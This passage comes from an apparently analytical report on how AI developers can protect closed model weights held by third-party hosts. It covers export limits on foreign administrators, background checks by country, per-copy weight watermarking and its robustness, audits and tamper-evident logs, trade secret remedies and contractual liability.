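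An order like this would be harder to obey on a host's premises. Anthropic could block access on servers it controlled, but a developer cannot switch off an air-gapped machine from outside. The host would have to remove access for every foreign administrator, including outsourced staff, within hours. Even the June exemption might not have covered the night shift, because Mondaq describes it as applying to the partners' employees, and outsourced technicians work for another company. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that contractors who can use a controlled model even indirectly may raise the same export questions as employees.

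To avoid discrimination, a developer's licence could require the host to limit access by nationality only when a law, export licence or government order demands it, and only as far as it demands. American export regulations do not treat permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons, so even then "US citizens only" would normally be too narrow. The host should also keep questions about nationality separate from its check on the right to work. General Motors paid $365,000 in a 2023 settlement after it combined the two and required permanent residents to show a foreign passport.

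Companies that host Mistral's models in Europe are subject to the EU's dual-use export regulation, which applies when controlled software or technology leaves the EU's customs territory, including by electronic transfer. Unlike the American rules, it does not treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A European host could still be exporting if it gives access to an administrator in India, but giving access to a foreign employee on site would not normally count.

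### Which checks are lawful where

The table assumes an ordinary private host with no government contract.

| Check | United States | France and Germany | United Kingdom | India | Who may see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people with access | Yes | Yes, after telling the staff | Yes, after telling the staff | Yes, after telling the staff | Host and developer |
| Identity and right to work | Yes, with the worker's choice of valid documents | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Aadhaar should be optional | Employer; certificate for the developer |
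| Previous jobs and qualifications | Yes, with notice and written permission if an agency reports | Yes, if relevant to the post | Yes | Yes; provident-fund records with the worker's cooperation | Employer; certificate for the developer |
| Criminal record | Yes, with written permission; only after a conditional offer in California and New York City | Only if relevant; the worker supplies the extract | Basic check | Local police or court search, often incomplete | Employer, which may not keep a copy in France; certificate for the developer |
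| Credit history | Yes, with written permission; some states and cities limit it to certain posts | Rarely | If relevant to the post | The worker can supply a report | Employer; certificate for the developer |
| Sanctions lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Employer; the developer may need to know of a confirmed match |
| Limit by citizenship | Only if a law, government order or government contract requires it | Only if a law requires it | Normally only if legislation requires it | A US order could bar access from India altogether | Employer; the developer learns only whether the person meets the legal condition |

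## Whether a leak would be traced and the loss made good

A host saves time and money if it promises to screen its administrators and then doesn't. It has little reason to keep that promise unless someone is likely to discover that it was broken and make the host pay. To recover its losses after a leak, the developer would have to discover the leak, trace it to a particular host, and find someone who owed it compensation and could pay.

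### Marking each host's copy

A weight watermark is a pattern of small changes to a model's weights that the developer can detect with a secret key. If every host receives a copy with a different pattern, the developer can tell which host a leaked file came from, as long as it has kept an accurate record of who received which pattern.

Mistral AI states in its partner terms that it uses measures "such as watermarking" to trace each model it supplies with access to the weights. The terms refer to "that specific copy", which suggests a different watermark for each host, though Mistral does not say so outright or give a success rate. Mistral's terms for direct customers and Google Cloud's terms for air-gapped deployments do not mention watermarks. Cohere reserves a general right to build in measures that verify or prevent unauthorised use.

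A useful watermark has to survive compression, as in the Miqu leak, and further training, since people ordinarily do both to a leaked model. Guo, Zhu and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo tested both in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), using three small models with roughly two to eight billion weights. They gave each user a separate mark. After compressing the models to eight or four bits per weight, they detected the mark every time, except in the smallest model at four bits, where the rate fell to 84%. Marking the largest model, a version of Llama 3, changed its average score on ten tests by no more than about half a point.

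For further training, Guo and colleagues calculated the success rate instead of counting it. They placed marks at 50 positions and treated the watermark as found if at least 30 passed a statistical test. If each position independently has an 80% chance of passing after training, the chance of finding the watermark is

Σₖ₌₃₀⁵⁰ C(50, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 99.96%.

With 100,000 users, Guo and colleagues put the chance of also matching an innocent user at 0.007%. For the smallest model, they assumed a 70% pass rate and lowered the threshold to 28. Tracing then had a 98.77% success rate and a 0.2% chance of a false match. A developer with 200 hosts would have far fewer innocent hosts to confuse with the culprit. They also simulated users who pooled their copies to hide the source. In one setting they could still detect up to eight participants, but detection became harder as the group grew.

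A watermark can also record more than a customer's name. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, with space for the time and the server or data centre the copy came from. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. After further training on 1.2 million tokens (pieces of words), fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. This was a light test, because 1.2 million tokens is only about a dozen novels' worth of text and somebody adapting a stolen model could easily use much more.

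Other results also suggest that watermarks can survive ordinary handling. The traceable mark described in *EmbTracker* (2026), for models that several parties train together, survived compression, further training and the removal of up to 30% of the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that existing watermarks for open models easily survived compression to eight or four bits, and that most also survived the removal of many weights. *AttnDiff* (2026), however, warns that weight watermarks may weaken under compression or heavy further training, and proposes recognising a model by features it already has. This method could prove that a leaked model was Mistral's, but it could not show which host had lost it, because every host's copy has the same features.

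There is much less evidence that the watermark would survive a thief who knows about it and tries to destroy it. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. Guo and colleagues tested several attacks, but they chose the attacks themselves, and their largest model was a small fraction of the size of a frontier model. A developer can reasonably expect to trace a careless leaker but not a skilled one.

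Tracing a leak also requires access to the stolen weights or the model's answers. Checking a weight watermark requires the weights themselves, as the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If somebody posts the file on a public website, the developer can download it and check. If a buyer runs the model behind an online service, the developer sees only its answers. Some watermarks appear in a model's answers, and *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports one that stayed detectable after compression and further training. But a criminal group or intelligence service that uses the stolen model privately exposes neither weights nor answers, so the most harmful thefts are among the hardest to trace.

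Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. At the bank in the earlier example, twelve administrators can open the same file, and a copy stolen by an outside intruder would carry the same mark. The developer could narrow the search by supplying a separately marked copy for the backup system, which would show whether the leak came from the backup or the live server. But a backup that the bank made itself would carry the same mark as the original.

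### What an auditor can see in an air-gapped room

Even without a leaked file to examine, the developer can send an auditor. At the bank, the auditor could compare the accounts on the server with the list of named administrators, look for extra copies of the weights, and match the drives' serial numbers to the custody record. The auditor could also compare personnel files with server records to see how soon the bank closed people's accounts after they left. Audits work well for checking personnel clauses because a missing certificate, or an account that stayed open for three weeks after a resignation, is still visible months later.

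Copying leaves much less evidence. Reading a file does not alter it, and many systems do not record every read unless configured to. In an air-gapped room, the auditor has only the host's logs, and an administrator with root access can often switch off logging or delete entries. Someone who removes a drive and clones it elsewhere creates no entry on the server. Clean logs are therefore weak evidence that nobody took the model, especially when the contract gives the host days or weeks of notice before an audit.

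Usage reports are no substitute, because the hosts do the counting and a stolen copy running on another machine adds nothing to the total.

A host can make its logs harder to falsify by sending them immediately to a second machine that the model's administrators do not control. The second machine can add to each entry a checksum computed from that entry and the previous checksum, so anyone who later deletes an entry breaks the sequence. Once a week, the host could read the latest checksum to the developer over the telephone, which would not require connecting the room to a network. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the earlier entries. The checksums would not reveal an event the system had never logged.

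The published audit clauses mainly help a developer collect unpaid fees. If an audit reveals unauthorised use, Mistral AI may require the host to pay the fees it should have paid or to destroy the unauthorised copies. A host found in breach also pays for the audit. These remedies suit a case where a bank has installed the model on too many servers, but they do little once a copy has left the host's premises.

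### Who can sue the technician

Suppose one of the bank's three night technicians leaks the weights. The technician has broken a promise to the outsourcing firm's subsidiary, but may not have broken one to the developer. The developer can sue the bank if the bank has breached the licence, and the bank can try to recover its own loss from the outsourcing firm, up to any limit in their contract. The developer usually has no contract with the firm. Mistral AI's partner terms give third parties no rights, and Google Public Sector's general contract gives them only those it expressly states. Outsourcing contracts often have similar wording, which would stop the developer from enforcing the firm's promises to the bank. A flow-down clause should therefore name the developer as entitled to enforce it.

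The developer might not be able to hold the company liable, as the employer, for a theft by one of its employees. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta. Other countries set different limits on employers' liability, but a technician who steals weights for a bribe is hardly doing the employer's work either.

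Trade secret law applies to the technician directly. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue anyone who acquires a secret by improper means, or who discloses or uses it knowing that it came from a breach of confidence. The information must be valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU Directive 2016/943 requires member states to provide similar protection if whoever lawfully controls the information has taken "reasonable steps" to keep it secret. A closed model's weights should qualify under both laws if the developer has guarded them.

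The American law covers conduct abroad only if the offender is an American person or organisation, or if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. An upload from India to an American website might meet the second condition. Otherwise the developer would probably have to sue in India, where secrets have traditionally depended on contracts and court-made rules for protection.

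An American court can award the owner's actual loss plus the thief's gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. It can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, it can order the seizure of property without warning the holder, which might recover a drive before anyone copies it. If the technician's confidentiality agreement omits a required notice about legal protection for whistleblowers, the employer cannot claim the extra damages or its legal fees from that technician.

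### Personnel clauses as evidence of secrecy

Personnel clauses can also help the developer show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secret. A technician's lawyer could argue that the developer sent its supposed secret to 200 companies without knowing who could open it. A developer that had required lists naming everyone with access, written confidentiality agreements and prompt removal of access would have a good answer. Courts do not expect perfect security, and the usual evidence is confidentiality agreements and restricted access. A developer could therefore probably satisfy the test without screening anyone, though a record of screening would strengthen its case.

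In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), an American appeals court applied Florida's similar law and held that a boat builder had not made reasonable efforts to protect its customer information. An employee with wide access to the information had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company had encouraged him to keep the information on his own laptop and phone. A developer that wrote strict personnel clauses and then ignored missing certificates would face a related difficulty, because the other side could use the unenforced clauses to show that the developer had known what care was needed. If Mistral had sued over the Miqu leak, a defendant could have quoted its chief executive's remark about distributing the model "quite openly".

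Model weights stop being secret once they are generally known. A court may still protect weights that were online for only an hour, but not weights that thousands of people have downloaded and shared. The leaker remains liable for destroying the secret, and people who obtained the model early may also be liable if they knew, or should have known, where it came from. The developer will probably be unable to stop everyone who finds it later.

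The technician is also unlikely to be able to pay. If a court ordered someone earning an ordinary salary to pay $20 million, the developer would collect a tiny part of it. The threat of prison may deter the technician, but compensation for the loss would have to come from the host.

### What the host would owe

The published contracts differ widely on the host's liability. Google Public Sector's general contract caps each party's liability at the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and excludes lost profits. Neither limit applies to a party's "infringement of the other party's Intellectual Property Rights", which include trade secret rights, but the contract makes no exception for breaches of confidentiality.

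If the bank had a contract like this and sold the weights itself, Google could claim its full loss. If a technician stole them because the bank had been careless, the bank would argue that it had broken a duty of confidentiality but had not infringed. That seems the better reading, since the exception to the cap covers a party's own infringement, and it would mean that the cap applies. However, the agreement's list of services does not include the air-gapped platform, and a corporate host's terms may differ.

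| | Google, public-sector agreement | Mistral, partner terms | Cohere, partner sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the host owes | 12 months' fees | None stated | None stated |
| Confidentiality breaches | Within the cap, unless they also infringe trade secret rights | Expressly unlimited | No cap applies |
| Developer's lost profits | Excluded, with the same exception | Not excluded | Not excluded |
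| Host must carry insurance | No | No | No |

Mistral AI's partner terms cap only Mistral's liability, and nothing in them limits either party's liability for breaching the confidentiality section. Cohere also caps only its own liability, at a year's payments. On paper, a bank that leaked either company's weights could be liable for the entire loss.

Unlimited liability helps the developer only if the bank has breached the contract. Mistral's confidentiality section requires due care, so a bank that took due care could owe nothing after a theft. Requiring a certificate for each technician would avoid much of the argument over whether the bank had been careful enough, because a missing certificate would itself be a breach. The developer would still have to show that the missing check had contributed to the leak, which is hard if the technician had a clean record. It would also have to prove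 how much it had lost. French and Californian law, which govern Mistral's partner terms, generally limit damages for breach of contract to losses the parties could have foreseen.

Both contracts also make the host cover certain claims by outsiders. If criminals used the leaked model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued Cohere, the host might have to pay for Cohere's defence and any damages, provided the claim related to the host's breach of the licence.

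### A two-million-dollar licence

A large bank would probably refuse unlimited liability and negotiate a cap. Suppose it pays $2 million a year in fees, its liability is capped at one year's fees, and the stolen model cost $100 million to train. The cap would cover 2% of the training cost. The $100 million is an invented figure, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

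Training cost overstates the developer's loss, because the developer still has the model and can keep selling it. Lost sales are a better measure. If 200 hosts each pay $2 million a year, the developer earns $400 million a year from them. A leak that reduced that income by 5% for one year would cost the developer $20 million, and the capped payment of $2 million would cover a tenth of that. If the contract also excluded lost profits, the developer might have to claim for other costs instead, such as the investigation.

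The cap also weakens the bank's reason to take care. In the earlier illustration, each of the bank's twelve administrators had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, for a combined risk of 0.12%. If the developer can trace a leak and prove its case half the time, and the bank then owes *L*, the bank's expected cost per year is 12 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × *L*. The table compares this with the savings from screening that removes 30% of the risk, and from cutting access to four people.

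| Amount owed after a proven leak | Expected cost per year | Saved by screening | Saved by cutting access to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (the cap) | $1,200 | $360 | $800 |
| $20 million (lost sales) | $12,000 | $3,600 | $8,000 |
| $100 million (training cost) | $60,000 | $18,000 | $40,000 |

Screening all twelve people costs about $3,600. With its liability capped, the bank would need ten years to earn that back, and by then the checks would be badly out of date. If it owed the full $20 million, screening would pay for itself in a year. These results depend on the invented leak rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the bank would recover the cost within a year even with the cap. The bank may also screen to protect its reputation or its own data, but the threat of damages alone gives a host with capped liability little reason to do it.

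### Agreed damages, insurance and termination

Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance for a particular breach, so the developer does not have to prove its loss. California courts generally enforce them between businesses unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties signed. A French judge may reduce a manifestly excessive sum or raise a derisory one. The developer should record how it estimated the figure, and the contract should state that the general liability cap does not apply to liquidated damages.

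A fixed sum for a leak would simplify the developer's claim, but the leak would still have to be traced. Smaller sums for breaches of the personnel clauses would probably influence the bank more, because an auditor can find those breaches even if nothing has leaked. If the bank owed $25,000 for each unscreened person with access, and an audit had a 50% chance of finding each one, skipping a $300 check would cost the bank $12,500 on average. A court might consider $25,000 high for a missing certificate, so the developer would need to justify the sum by the risk to the weights, and perhaps accept less when the bank corrects the lapse promptly.

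Insurance can provide money that an outsourcing firm or a medium-sized manufacturer lacks. But cyber policies typically pay for investigations, interrupted business and claims over personal data, and many exclude the lost value of trade secrets. Policies against employee theft often cover only money and physical property. Some also exclude liability that a company has only because it signed a contract, which could rule out an agreed sum of $10 million. The developer should therefore ask to see policy wording that covers a licensor's claim for leaked confidential information. Google Public Sector promises its customers at least $2 million of cyber cover for Google's own errors, but does not ask customers to insure against theirs. An insurer that covered the weights might ask about staff screening before setting the premium, which would give the host another reason to screen.

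Termination harms the host immediately, whatever the cap on its liability. A bank that has built its customer service around a model could need months to replace it. Mistral AI may suspend a host that breaches its terms, and may terminate if the host does not remedy a material breach within 30 days. Cohere allows 14 days. Either period is long enough to screen a technician the host had missed, but a leak cannot be remedied. If the model runs in an air-gapped room, the developer also depends on the host to switch it off.

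Termination can also discourage hosts from reporting leaks. If the bank expects to lose the model whenever it reports a theft, a manager who finds an unexplained copy has a reason to say nothing, and the developer may never find out. The licence could guarantee that a host keeps its access while the two companies investigate, but only if it had complied with the personnel clauses and reported the suspected leak within 24 hours.
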